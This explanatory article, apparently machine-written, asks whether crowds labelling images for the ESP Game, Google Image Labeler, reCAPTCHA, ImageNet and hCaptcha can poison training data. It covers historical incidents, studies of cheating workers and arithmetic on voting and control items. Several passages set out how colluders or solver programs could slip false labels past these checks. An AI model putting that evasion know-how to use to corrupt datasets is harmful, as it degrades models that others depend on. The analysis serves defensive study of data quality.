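# Can crowds who label images corrupt the training data of machine-learning systems?

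## How crowds label images and how their labels become training data

Crowdsourced image labelling means collecting short answers about pictures from many people, most of them untrained and unknown to the collector. Some are playing a game, while others want to get past a test on a website, earn a few cents for a task, or help a project they like. Developers use some of their answers to train image-recognition models, so a crowd that wanted to damage such a model would seem to have an opportunity to do so.

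For a crowd to corrupt a machine-learning system through its labels, people must submit false answers on purpose, those answers must get past the checks and voting that decide what enters the dataset, and the resulting false labels must change how the trained model behaves. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. For example, pranksters can fill a labelling game with nonsense that never reaches a dataset, and a researcher can damage a model with false labels that no crowd could have planted. Here, a labeller is anyone who supplies a label for an image, whether a player, website visitor, volunteer or paid worker. A false label is one that does not describe the image, whatever the reason.

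### What a model does with a label

Most image-recognition models learn by supervised training, which starts with a large set of images, each paired with a stored label such as "cat". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class. A training program computes a penalty for the mismatch between this output and the stored label (commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label), then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. The program goes through the whole set many times. The developer then tests the model on new images. In the yearly contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), entrants trained models on about 1.28 million labelled images in 1,000 classes, and the organisers scored the models on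 100,000 test images whose labels they withheld.

The training program uses every label as given, whether it is true or false. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". With the correct label, the penalty is about 0.1. If someone has stored "dog" instead, the penalty is about 3.9, and the program pushes the model hard towards the wrong answer, while the correctly labelled cats in the set push it back. The damage therefore depends on how many false labels there are and where they fall. Random errors (random noise) push the model in many directions and partly cancel out, but an adversary can place errors (chosen noise) so that they all push it the same way. False labels among the test images distort the model's score but don't change the model.

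### The ESP Game

The ESP Game went online in August 2003. Its designers, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University, described its rules in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). Every 30 seconds, a server pairs the waiting players at random and starts a batch of games. Partners see the same image but cannot communicate or see each other's guesses. Each types guesses until both have entered the same word, then they score points and move to the next image. They have two and a half minutes to agree on up to 15 images. Players are told to type what their partner is typing, not to describe the image. But because the image is the only thing they share, describing it is the easiest way to match, and the word they agree on becomes a label.

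Once a pair has agreed on a word for an image, the server shows it to later pairs as a taboo word, which they may not enter. If "bag" and "brown" are taken, the next pair has to agree on another word, such as "purse". Taboo words make the game harder and the labels more specific. They also limit what a cheat can achieve, because each image collects a list of words, and adding a false word doesn't remove the true ones.

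The game's designers, von Ahn and Dabbish, expected cheating and worried that somebody would post on a popular website that everyone should type "a" for every image. Their main defence is to pair players at random. If 1% of players follow the scheme, two of them meet in about one game in 10,000. But the chance grows with the square of the share, so at 30% they meet in 9% of games. The designers therefore had other defences. The server does not pair two players who have the same internet address. A sharp fall in the average time that pairs need to agree would reveal a mass scheme, and the server could then match players with recordings of earlier honest games, against which typing "a" would score no points.

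The 2004 version of the game accepted a label once a single pair of players agreed on it. In a 2006 talk at Google, von Ahn described two stricter checks, both of which have since become standard in crowd labeling.

One safeguard is the test image, for which the operators already know the words that people commonly enter. The server mixes test images in at random and stores a pair's words only if the players label the test images properly. Such items are generally called control items or gold questions. They work best against people who always answer falsely. In a hypothetical session of 15 images, three of them tests, a player who types nonsense throughout fails the first test, but a player who lies about one image chosen at random has a four in five chance of avoiding the tests.

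The other check is repetition. The operators occasionally clear an image's taboo list and show the image to new pairs, and they store a label only after *N* pairs have agreed on it. The number of independent answers collected for each image is called the redundancy, and the rule that turns those answers into one stored label is called the aggregation. The simplest rule is majority vote, which keeps the answer most labellers gave. The ESP Game's rule is stricter in one respect, because it requires a fixed number of pairs to agree on the same word.

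Von Ahn derived a guarantee from these two checks. Let *X* be the probability that a label is corrupt even though the players passed all their test images. If *N* pairs must agree on the label, the probability that it is corrupt falls to *X* to the power *N*. If *X* is one in ten and *N* is three, that probability is one in a thousand. He told his audience that these mechanisms "fully prevent cheating" and that he had not seen cheating spoil the labels in more than 15 million agreements from about 75,000 players.

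The arithmetic is right if the *N* repetitions are independent, as von Ahn himself assumed, so that a corrupt answer from one pair makes a corrupt answer from the next no more likely. That is reasonable for typing slips but not for a campaign, which raises the danger for many pairs at the same time. Suppose *X* is 0.001 on ordinary days and 0.5 on one day in a hundred, when some website has sent a crowd of pranksters. The average is about 0.006, and with *N* at three the formula gives roughly two chances in ten million. Yet if an image's three rounds all fall on the same day, the chance is one in eight on the bad day and averages more than one in a thousand over the hundred days. That is several thousand times the formula's figure. Raising *N* helps much less than the formula implies, and spreading an image's rounds over weeks would help more.

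Players' labels can fail to be independent even when no one is malicious. For *Rethinking the ESP Game* (2009), Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber built a program that plays the game without looking at the image. It uses a statistical model of which words go together to predict the next label from those already there. Such guesses tend to be obvious words, so they do harm mostly by adding little information. Still, two players can agree because both read the same taboo list, and their agreement is then weak evidence that either of them studied the picture.

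In the first four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish then asked 15 people who had not played to judge the first six words for each of 20 images, and the judges found that only 1.7% of the words had nothing to do with the picture. This small sample from ordinary play supports the claim that honest strangers produce sensible labels, but it provides almost no evidence about what a determined group could do. The reported attempts at coordinated mislabelling took place on Google Image Labeler, a version that Google ran later.

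### reCAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to keep out automated programs, typically by asking the visitor to read distorted characters. *reCAPTCHA* (2008), by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes a system that used visitors' answers to transcribe words from scanned books and newspapers. Because the images showed words rather than objects, the results are only indirect evidence about labelling photographs of cats or traffic lights. Von Ahn and colleagues suggested that a similar method might serve to tag images, and the rules for checking answers also apply to image tagging.

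Two text-recognition programs first read each scanned page. If they disagreed on a word, or a reading was not in the dictionary, the system marked the word as suspicious and passed it to humans. Each visitor saw two distorted words in random order, the unknown word and a control word whose answer the system already had. If the visitor typed the control word correctly, the system let them through and recorded their other answer as a plausible guess.

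The system combined readings by weighted vote. Each human answer counted as one vote and each program's reading as half a vote, and a reading needed at least 2.5 votes to win. Two matching human answers settled a word if one of the programs agreed, and three settled it even if both programs disagreed. If the human answers differed, the system asked more people and took the reading with the most votes. About 68% of words needed only two human answers, and about 4% needed six or more or proved unreadable.

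The same process also produced new control words, which the system used to check later visitors. An unknown word became a control word when its first three human answers matched one another and differed from both programs' readings. If those three visitors had given the same deliberately wrong answer, the system would have recorded a wrong transcription and then rejected later visitors who read the word correctly.

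Von Ahn and colleagues recognized this risk and called such poisoning infeasible. An attacker would have to get three different control words right, and with a vocabulary of over 100,000 words the chance of guessing all three is one in 10 to the power 15. This rules out an attack by a program that guesses blindly, but not one by people, who can read the control word. Von Ahn and colleagues themselves reported that visitors passed 96.1% of the time. Someone who could not tell which of the two words was the control, and who falsified one at random, would still leave the control word intact half the time, so three such people would all pass about once in eight tries.

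Dilution protected the system against human liars. Three matching false answers had to land on the same word, out of the 4 million or more that the system settled every day. Suppose that 1% of all recorded answers came from people who had agreed always to type the same false word. The chance that they gave all of the first three answers to a given word would be one in a million, or about four words a day. At 10%, it would be one in a thousand, or some 4,000 words a day. In all such schemes, the success of an attack depends on the share of answers that colluding labellers control, and the theory of voting makes this dependence exact.

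Von Ahn and colleagues compared the system's output for 50 *New York Times* articles with careful manual transcriptions. The system got 99.1% of words right (216 errors in 24,080), against 83.5% for a standard text-recognition program. The 99.1% figure covers every word, including the easy ones that no visitor saw. They estimated that about a quarter of words were suspicious, so if all 216 errors had fallen among those, the error rate there would have been between 3 and 4%. But the most common errors came from the programs misjudging where words began and ended. Like the ESP Game's figures, this result comes from ordinary visitors who wanted to get on with their business.

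### Paid tasks and volunteers

The clearest case of crowd labels becoming training data is ImageNet, the collection that supplied the training images for the contest mentioned above. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups nouns by meaning, and used search engines to find candidate images for each category. Only about one search result in ten was accurate, so the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to sort the images. Each worker was shown a category's definition with a set of candidate images and marked the ones that contained the object.

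Several workers judged each image, and it entered the dataset only if a convincing majority approved it. The number of votes needed depended on the category. For each category, the team had at least ten people vote on an initial sample of images, then used the results to estimate how reliable a given pattern of votes was. For "cat" and "Burmese cat", the estimated probabilities that an image was good were as follows.

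| Votes on the image | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Workers then voted one at a time on each remaining image in the category until its score passed a preset threshold. If the threshold were 0.95, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image of a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. The method saves money, and it is sound as long as later voters resemble those in the sample. Two yes votes from one person with two accounts would also score 0.97, so the scores in the table depend on the independence assumption too.

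When Deng and colleagues had a separate group verify a sample of categories, 99.7% of the images were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five errors, so 99.7% of those were also correct. Both checks tested whether the named object was in the picture, which is easier to judge than whether the label was the best one available. Neither paper mentions using control images, which have known answers, for these yes-or-no labels, although Russakovsky and colleagues did use them in a related job where workers checked outlines drawn around objects.

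Labels from the ESP Game reached training sets much less directly. Its designers hoped the labels would be used for training, but Deng and colleagues noted in 2009 that only about 60,000 of the game's images were publicly available. They also noted that the labels were mostly general words ("bird", seldom "sparrow") and did not distinguish a river bank from a financial one. Corrupting the game at that time would have affected few outside researchers' models.

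Volunteer projects ask for the same kind of judgement without pay or points. An early one, the Open Mind Initiative, collected answers from ordinary internet users and fed them to learning programs. Volunteers have one less reason to cheat because they aren't paid. But because these projects depend on goodwill, they can't burden volunteers with as many tests.

### Who might give false labels, and what they control

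Careless labellers are the most common source of false labels. They misread the definition or click the wrong box without meaning any harm. Most of their errors differ from one labeller to the next, so voting removes them well. Voting fails when an image is misleading, because many careful people then make the same mistake.

Bored and profit-seeking labellers have goals other than producing a good dataset. A paid worker may answer without looking in order to finish more tasks. Such a worker is a spammer, meaning someone who is saving effort, not trying to do damage. A bored player may type jokes. The ESP Game rewards agreement on any word, so a player who cares only about the score can gain by arranging answers with others beforehand. Von Ahn reported that spam companies were hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs all day. A hired solver has a reason to get the control word right but no reason to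 care about the other word.

Protesters give false answers to make a point, perhaps because they resent working unpaid for a company or dislike what it does with the images. Hostile labellers want the model to fail, either generally or in a particular way. Both are adversarial labellers because they target the dataset, but they are likely to organise differently. A protest needs publicity, which warns the operator, while a small hostile group can keep quiet, lie rarely, and answer honestly wherever it suspects a control item.

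Labelers choose their own answers, but only within the format of the task. An ESP player can type any word of up to 13 letters. An ImageNet worker can only say yes or no to an image proposed for a category, so they cannot choose its label and can at most help to admit a wrong image or exclude a right one.

Labellers have much less control over which image they see. In the ESP Game, the server picks the image, and a player can skip it only if their partner agrees. A reCAPTCHA visitor could ask for a new pair of words but could not choose which. Paid workers can target a category more easily because the task names it, so someone who wanted to damage "Burmese cat" would at least know when they were labelling it. In general, the less control labellers have over what they see, the more of them it takes to cast several false votes on the same image.

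An attacker's influence on voting depends most on how many accounts they control. One person posing as many labellers through separate accounts, usually called Sybil accounts, can supply several of the supposedly independent answers. The ESP Game's address check stops a player from being paired with a second account on the same connection, but it doesn't stop someone with access to many connections, or a hundred real people who have agreed on their answers beforehand.

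## Reported attempts to corrupt labelling games and CAPTCHAs

### "Carcinoma" on Google Image Labeler

Google launched Image Labeler, its licensed version of the ESP Game, on 31 August 2006 to improve its image search. Within a month, players were scoring matches with words that had nothing to do with the pictures. The usual words were "abrasives", "accretion", "bequeathing", "carcinoma", "congenita", "diphosphonate", "entrepreneurialism", "forbearance" and "googley". By 28 September, a reader had mentioned this in a comment on Google engineer Matt Cutts's blog.

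The designers of the ESP Game had feared that a popular website would publish words for players to type, but Image Labeler players learned such words from one another. Until about November 2006, they could see a partner's guesses during play by moving the mouse over the picture, and after that they could still look them up once the game had ended. A player who saw a partner answer a photograph of a beach with "carcinoma" could try it on the next partner. Some did this for amusement and others for points. A match earned 100 points whatever the word was, and a game lasted 90 seconds. If an honest pair needs ten seconds to agree on a picture, it scores 900 points in a game, while a pair that agrees on nonsense words in three seconds scores 3,000.

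Random pairing, the ESP Game's main defence, probably helped the words to spread. If one player in a hundred uses them, someone who plays 50 games with random partners has about a 40% chance of meeting at least one such player and picking up the habit.

Using several words also suited the rules, because a word became taboo for a picture after one match, so nine words gave nine chances. Their initials run from *a* to *g*, which would have helped two strangers try them in the same order, though it is only a guess that anyone chose them for that reason. The points encouraged false labels even without a scheme. When a picture failed to load, experienced players typed "x", "blank" or "none", because passing scored nothing and a partner with the same empty screen might type the same word.

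Google took more than four months to stop the abuse. By 7 February 2007 it had changed the game to filter out the words. Players had also come to treat certain pictures as signals to switch to nonsense, and when one of these appeared, the game now immediately announced that the partner wanted to pass. In a revision of 13 March, Google temporarily removed these pictures. During the same months, regular players noticed partners who always gave the same labels in the same order, and thought they were robots. These partners may have been recordings of earlier games, which the ESP Game's designers had proposed as a defence.

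Such a filter blocks only the words on its list, and players could have started a new list the next day. Google's later changes did not remove the temptation to enter false labels. From May 2007 the game gave more points for specific labels, so that "man" might earn 50 points and "Bill Gates" 140, but it still did not check whether a label was true. Two players who both typed "Jupiter" for a picture of Saturn would presumably have earned the higher score. "Jupiter" is also far more damaging than "carcinoma", because nobody reading through a list of labels would notice it.

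The incident is good evidence that ordinary players will deliberately give false answers, in large enough numbers that the operator has to redesign the game, but it is poor evidence of an attack on a dataset. Some players came to distrust the game and called it exploitative and deceptive, but they said they entered the nonsense words for fun and points. Most public knowledge of the affair comes from players, who could see the game change but not Google's database. Test images, one of the extra checks that von Ahn described in 2006, might have kept the words out of the database. Waiting for several pairs to agree, another of those checks, would have helped less, since any two players who knew the words could supply another agreement. Any false labels that got through would have put the wrong pictures into search results, but nobody has reported that Google trained a model on those labels.

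### The reCAPTCHA flood of 2009

In the spring of 2009, some users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, set out to rig *Time* magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people. They wanted the board's founder, known as moot, to win and the initials of the top 21 names to spell out a private joke. According to the Music Machinery blog post *moot wins, Time Inc. loses*, they wrote programs that cast thousands of votes a minute. About two weeks before the result, *Time* added a reCAPTCHA to the poll, and the programs immediately stopped working.

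The group first tried to write software that could read the distorted words, but gave up after a few days. Its members then planned to type the control word correctly and answer every unknown word with the same obscene word. Once enough of the unknown words had become control words, a program that typed only the obscene word would have passed often enough to resume voting. The group also liked the idea that digitised books would contain the word for years.

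The group wanted to corrupt the dataset mainly to get the voting programs running again, and it dropped the plan when it saw that the poll would close first. Its members voted by hand instead. About a dozen people did most of the work, with some help from the wider message board. A motivated voter could cast 30 votes a minute, the group peaked at about 200 a minute, and a few people put in more than 40 hours. The group had calculated that it needed 191,209 votes but later found ways to manage with fewer, and it restored its message before *Time* published the result.

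A day after the result, Scott C (2009), in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, asked the developers on their support forum for a post-mortem, because he was about to protect a similar poll. The reCAPTCHA team replied that the attackers had typed about 200,000 CAPTCHAs by hand, which took them hundreds of hours. Their programs had previously cast tens of millions of votes. Von Ahn told Music Machinery that the flood "simply doesn't work". The service showed more than 400 million CAPTCHAs a week and sent each word to several random visitors. He wrote that the group would have had to submit at least 100 times more to have any effect, and even then would have faced other defences. Ben Maurer, the chief engineer, added that the system had filters for people who always type offensive answers.

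Nobody has reported how many of the 200,000 entries contained the obscene word. The number may be much smaller than 200,000, because the group soon found that it could pass by typing only the word it took for the control, which roughly doubled its speed. Those entries gave no false answer for the unknown word. Von Ahn assumed in his reply that every entry contained the obscene word, which gives an upper limit on what the group could have achieved.

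### How many words could the group have captured?

Colluding labellers who control 200,000 of 400 million collected answers have a vote share, *s*, of 0.0005. No text-recognition program would have read the scanned words as the obscene word, so that word needed three human votes to be accepted. If the group's answers were spread randomly across the words, the chance that the first three answers to a given word all came from the group was *s* cubed, or 1.25 in 10 billion.

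Each word needed about 2.6 answers on average, based on figures from von Ahn and colleagues. At that rate, 400 million answers a week settle about 154 million words. Multiplying by the chance of capturing each word gives 0.02 captured words a week, so the group would have had to keep up its effort for about a year to expect to capture one.

A false word can win even if the three false answers are not consecutive. Suppose one honest visitor answers among the liars and one of the two programs agrees with the honest reading. That reading then has one and a half votes, short of the two and a half it needs, so the false word can still reach three votes first. Counting these cases makes capture about four times as likely. The table shows both figures, assuming the system had no other defences.

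| Vote share *s* | False answers a week | Words captured by three false answers in a row | Words captured if one honest answer may come between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 200,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.005 | 2 million | 19 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 20 million | 19,000 | 74,000 |

Each row has ten times as many false answers as the one above it and a thousand times as many captured words. The bottom row is von Ahn's "100 times more", which looks about right as the point where the attack would start to succeed. Even there, the group would have captured at most one word in 2,000. At 30 entries a minute, the fastest speed anyone in the group reported, 20 million entries would have taken about 11,000 hours, or about 280 people typing full time for a week.

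The calculation spreads the false answers evenly over the week, which understates the risk, because people who organise a campaign tend to work in bursts. At its peak the group typed about 200 entries a minute, or about 0.5% of the roughly 40,000 the whole service received, which is ten times its average share for the week. If the group had typed all 200,000 entries at that pace, in about 17 hours, and the system had collected all the answers to each word within the same hours, the expected number of captured words would have been about two. This is a hundred times the 0.02 expected with an even spread, but still harmless.

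The filters make corruption harder, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. A reader of the blog pointed out that the offensive-word filter would not have caught repeated entries of "cabbage". Maurer replied that there were other filters, which he did not describe, and that even without the offensive-word filter, getting reCAPTCHA to return a false result was "essentially impossible".

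Von Ahn and colleagues had published a defence a year earlier that relied on control words being hard to guess, but it did not help here because the 4chan group could read them. Only the much larger number of honest answers protected the database, and a smaller service would have had much less protection. If reCAPTCHA had received 4 million answers a week, the same 200,000 entries would have made up 5% of them and could have corrupted about 190 words, each through three false answers in a row.

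The same people rigged the poll with the same hours of typing. Each CAPTCHA they solved on *Time*'s site counted as one vote, and no second visitor had to confirm it. To corrupt reCAPTCHA's data, they needed three matching false answers for the same word, out of more than a hundred million words.

The developers had a product to defend, and von Ahn asked Music Machinery to change its wording so that readers would not think anyone had hacked reCAPTCHA. They also did not say how many false answers they had received or thrown away. But the arithmetic supports their account by a wide margin, and most of the figures in it were published before the attack. The two numbers that come only from their replies, 400 million and 200,000, would have to be badly wrong to change the result. If the service had been a tenth of the stated size, the group would still have captured only about two words.

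### Where the answers go today

In 2014 Google began to replace the distorted words with pictures. Visitors were shown nine and had to pick those that matched a description, such as "wine". Google had long told the public that solving its CAPTCHAs helps to annotate images and build machine-learning datasets, and lecture notes from Rutgers University repeat the claim. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, in *I Am Robot* (2016), tested the image version without access to Google's system and found signs that it worked like the old one. They could pass after picking all the right pictures and one wrong one, and in a few cases after picking two right and two wrong. They inferred that a challenge may mix control images with images whose content Google did not yet know, so that a visitor who picked the controls correctly would also label the others. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that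 Google allowed mistakes because the pictures were so small that people could not always tell what was in them.

The use of people's answers has caused resentment. Pixel Envy's *ReCAPTCHA and Touch Faith* describes a 2015 class action in which the plaintiff complained that Google was using visitors as unpaid labour to transcribe books. The court dismissed the case the next year because no statute gives a value to the few seconds it takes to transcribe a word. Such resentment might lead people to give false labels in protest, though in this case it led to a lawsuit.

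Google's statements about how it uses reCAPTCHA data have since become narrower. On an earlier page, Google Cloud, which sells the service to businesses, promised to process hardware and software information only to run and improve reCAPTCHA and for general security. That wording does not obviously cover which pictures a visitor clicks. In a 2021 announcement quoted by Pixel Envy, Google called reCAPTCHA Enterprise "a pure security product" and said it used the information for no other purpose. Sheik (2026), in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*, announced on Google's behalf that from 2 April 2026 the company would handle the data only on the instructions of the websites that use the service. In Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google now commits to processing customers' data only as needed to provide, maintain and secure reCAPTCHA.

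On a plain reading, these terms would stop Google from using visitors' clicks as labels for its maps or image search. However, neither text mentions the clicks, so it is unclear whether they count as customers' data. The terms would also allow a model that recognises pictures for reCAPTCHA's own purposes. Someone who clicks the wrong traffic lights today to sabotage a self-driving car cannot know whether the clicks are used as training data.

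Many visitors no longer have to solve a CAPTCHA. *Screenshots and metadata for 214 reCAPTCHA challenges* (Pettis, 2024) records every reCAPTCHA that Pettis met in a year of ordinary browsing up to September 2023. Of these, 77 were completely hidden, and the other 137 include some that showed only a small logo and asked for nothing. One person's browsing is not a representative sample of the web, but the result is consistent with how the service works, since it gives puzzles mainly to visitors whose behaviour looks suspicious. If Google does collect labels from the puzzles, they come largely from those visitors.

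hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, openly uses its puzzles to label training data. Its *Cost-effective data labeling at scale* offers machine-learning companies millions of labelling tasks a day. Customers choose how much accuracy to pay for, up to 99.99% confidence for safety-critical work, and the company uses the answers to estimate how hard each question is and which answer is probably right. Customers can supply images with known answers to check the labellers. If they have none, the company can in most cases build such a set while the tasks run. As with reCAPTCHA's home-made control words, early false answers could then become the standard for judging later ones. The company also offers to show customers labelled samples for approval, which would reduce that risk if customers check them carefully.

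*A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System* (Hossen and Hei, 2021) reports that answers with one wrong picture deliberately added to the right ones passed a single-puzzle test 73.5% of the time. An attacker who gave one false answer per puzzle would therefore usually have got through, at least at that time. The false answer might still not be counted, and hCaptcha tries not to let visitors see when it has detected them. The reCAPTCHA team had given Scott C similar advice for his poll, which was to accept suspicious votes and remove them later. An attacker facing such a system gets no feedback, so cannot tell which false answers are counted.

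hCaptcha's *Working as an individual data labeler* warns that anyone who tries to answer many questions will probably run into a limit or a ban, and that the company may reject answers for poor quality. Hossen and Hei saw little sign of such limits when they sent 200 requests, half a minute apart, from each of three addresses, but they could not see whether hCaptcha kept the answers.

Google still openly collects labels through one app, Crowdsource, which it released in August 2016. Volunteers choose a topic, such as cars, and answer "yes", "no" or "skip" when asked whether a picture shows one. Google asks other volunteers to confirm the answers, and says it then uses the answers to train the programs behind services such as Maps and Translate. Google closed Image Labeler in September 2011 and brought it back in 2016 in a form similar to Crowdsource, with volunteers confirming or rejecting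 a category that the picture already has.

The yes-or-no format stops attackers from entering unrelated words such as "carcinoma", but it makes false answers easier to match. On Image Labeler and reCAPTCHA, nonsense or obscene words counted only when the attackers had agreed on the same word. Two people who both lie about whether a picture shows a car will give the same answer without coordinating, and two who click at random will agree half the time. Volunteers on Crowdsource can also choose their topic, so a group targeting cars could spend all its answers there. Its share of the votes on car pictures would then be far higher than its share of votes across the app.

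### When programs do the answering

All these schemes assume that a person is answering, which has been uncertain for a decade. Sivakorn and colleagues' program solved 70.78% of Google's image puzzles in about 19 seconds each, and Google changed its system after they reported their findings. Five years later, Hossen and Hei's program solved 259 of 270 hCaptcha puzzles, or 95.93%, on a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the services have changed their puzzles, so neither result applies directly to 2026. Neither study measured how many of the answers on live websites come from programs. Pixel Envy cites 2023 research that found paid humans behind the popular solving services, and notes that some of these services now advertise AI instead.

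The need for human labour limited attackers in 2009, but a capable program removes that limit. In the earlier example of a service that receives 400 million answers a week, supplying 5% of the answers by hand would take some 280 full-time typists. At the speed that Hossen and Hei measured, it would take about 620 copies of a small program running day and night. The attacker would still have to spread these copies over many internet addresses to avoid notice. The argument that poisoning is infeasible because a program cannot read the control item no longer holds for puzzles that programs can solve.

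Most people who run such programs want to get into a website and have no interest in the dataset, but their answers could still harm it. The image-recognition model that Hossen and Hei used was right on a little over 88% of its own test images, yet it passed nearly 96% of the puzzles, partly because hCaptcha accepted answers with small errors. A program can therefore pass while mislabelling some of the pictures. Copies of the same program also make the same mistakes. If three of the answers to a picture come from such copies, they may agree on a false label without collusion or intent, and a voting rule would treat their agreement as strong evidence that the label is correct.

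The old reCAPTCHA collected useful answers because it asked only about words that programs had failed to read. Hossen and Hei gathered 5,000 hCaptcha puzzles in 2020 and found only nine kinds of object, all of which already appeared in labelled pictures in a public dataset. A developer could get most of these labels from an existing model, so they are worth little. Companies will pay for answers about pictures that models still get wrong, and on those pictures a person who lies has fewer reliable answers to contend with.

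Outsiders probably heard of these two attempts only because they were conspicuous. The false labels on Image Labeler were absurd, and every partner could see them. The 4chan group boasted about its plan, and one member returned to Scott C's forum thread to warn that the group's strength lay in its numbers. A group that quietly labelled Saturn as Jupiter would have given players nothing to remark on, and an operator who found it would have had good reason to delete the answers without announcing it. The shortage of other reports is therefore weak evidence that such attempts are rare. Only the operators could count the false labels that entered their datasets, and in these two cases they published no count.

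## Studies of real labellers: how they misbehave and how well checks catch them

Researchers can hire workers and count their false answers. Most studies of this kind observed paid workers, who were often filling in surveys, rating products or transcribing words rather than labelling photographs. The studies provide fairly clear evidence about people who cheat to save effort, but much less about people who want to damage a dataset.

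### How paid workers cut corners

In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) recruited 1,000 workers through CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 20 cents each to fill in a 34-question survey. To see how workers behave under few restrictions, they left out some of the platform's usual quality controls and paid everyone regardless of their answers. The survey included two attention checks, which are simple control items that anyone who reads them can answer.

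Of the 1,000 workers, 432 failed at least one of these checks. Of the 568 who passed both, 335 answered everything else properly and 233 did not. Five experts then read the answers of the 665 workers who had failed a check or answered poorly, and sorted these workers into types with almost no disagreement. Nearly 60% of those who had failed a check were "fast deceivers", who pasted the same text into several boxes or typed strings such as "adasd". Among the 233 who had passed both checks but answered poorly, about 65% were "rule breakers", who did things like giving fewer keywords than the question asked for. Around 13% of the 665 were "smart deceivers", who followed the format but entered irrelevant words, such as "one, two, three" as keywords for a task. About 2.5% had ignored the entry requirements, and just over 6% had answered well but failed an attention check.

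These percentages allow a rough estimate of how well the two checks worked. If the 6% refers to the 665 workers whom the experts classified, about 40 careful workers failed a check and 335 passed both, a false-alarm rate of around 11%. The checks also caught about 390 workers who gave poor answers, or about 63% of all who did. They did worst against the smart deceivers, the workers who took the most trouble to cheat. More than half of these roughly 86 workers passed both checks.

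Gadiraju and colleagues call these workers "malicious", but they use the word for anyone whose motives depart from the instructions, and they warn that one cannot infer a worker's intent from answers alone. Nearly all of these workers look like spammers who wanted the 20-cent payment, and answers like "one, two, three" would do little to help someone trying to steer a survey.

These rates may not apply to image labelling. Workers gave fewer acceptable answers when a question took more effort, and clicking "yes" under a picture takes much less effort than describing a past task, so fewer people may be tempted to cheat. Those who do are harder to spot than workers who type "adasd", because a random click on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time.

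### Will workers give false answers on request?

In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014), Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar tested whether an attacker could hire workers on Mechanical Turk to corrupt a dataset. They posted a target task that asked workers to type the text shown in a picture. Under a different name, they posted an attack task that sent workers to the target task and told them what to do there. Each task paid five cents, and 1,140 people took part across all the experiments.

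When the attack task only required workers to do the target task and report back, 73.8% did so. In another version, the picture showed a scrawled "fun" that could also be read as "gun" or "sun", and the attack task required workers to type "sun". The completion rate did not fall (75.0%), and "sun" replaced "gun" as the most common answer. In a third version, the picture clearly showed the word "length", but workers were again supposed to type "sun". Significantly fewer workers completed this version, and of those who saw the picture, 28% typed "sun" and the rest typed "length".

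Typing a word from a picture is the same job reCAPTCHA visitors did, so this is fairly direct evidence about crowd transcription. It suggests that an attacker can buy false answers cheaply but unreliably. At five cents a recruit and a 28% success rate, each false answer would cost about 18 cents. If three recruits answered for the same picture, at least two would give the false word, and so win a majority vote, about 19% of the time. If only half of the labellers were recruits and the rest were honest, that would fall to about 5%.

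The scrawled word is the more worrying case. Workers who would not label "length" as "sun" were willing to label an unclear image the way a stranger told them to, and honest votes on such images are already split.

These workers had no grievance against the target task, and some may have thought the odd instruction was a test. The experiment therefore measures obedience to a small paid request, and people with their own reasons to do harm might behave quite differently. A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (2015), found that about a third of workers would pass on potentially sensitive information from another task, and that higher pay could double this share. Higher pay may well make workers more willing to give false labels too, though that is not the same as leaking information.

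An attacker who recruits in public also risks being reported, since some workers contacted the researchers about the attack task. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that platforms reward such reports and assign the work themselves, so that recruits cannot all pick the same task.

### Control items

Someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no questions will get ten control items right about once in a thousand attempts. A labeller who deliberately mislabels 10% of images and answers the rest correctly will pass the same check 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if she cannot tell control items from ordinary images, and every time if she can. Labellers who share what they know about a project's control items therefore weaken the check for the whole project.

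A platform can use more control items or allow fewer mistakes, but honest labellers make mistakes too. The table shows how often three kinds of labeller would pass, assuming an honest one mislabels 3% of items.

| Control items | Mistakes allowed | Random clicker passes | Labeller who falsifies 10% passes | Honest labeller passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 35% | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 74% | 97% |
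| 50 | 0 | almost never | 0.5% | 22% |
| 50 | 3 | almost never | 25% | 94% |

The strictest rule stops nearly every labeller who falsifies one image in ten, but it also rejects most honest labellers. The rule in the last row is a tolerable compromise for a project in which each person labels thousands of images, but it requires 50 control items, and a visitor who solves one CAPTCHA will never see that many. None of these rules would stop a careful person who falsifies only 1% of images, because she would pass more often than the honest labeller in every row.

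The timing of control items also matters. Many workers in Gadiraju and colleagues' survey answered the first open question acceptably but gave worse answers later. Of those who gave their first bad answer on the second open question, more than 95% gave at least one more bad answer afterwards. Fatigue may not be the reason, since the later questions were often harder, but a test given only at the start would have missed these workers.

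Control items have a major advantage over voting because they check each labeller against known answers, so it doesn't matter how many of the others are lying. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021) point out in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* that a statistical comparison of labellers with one another can mistake a large group that always gives wrong answers for the honest majority, whereas a few control items easily expose the group.

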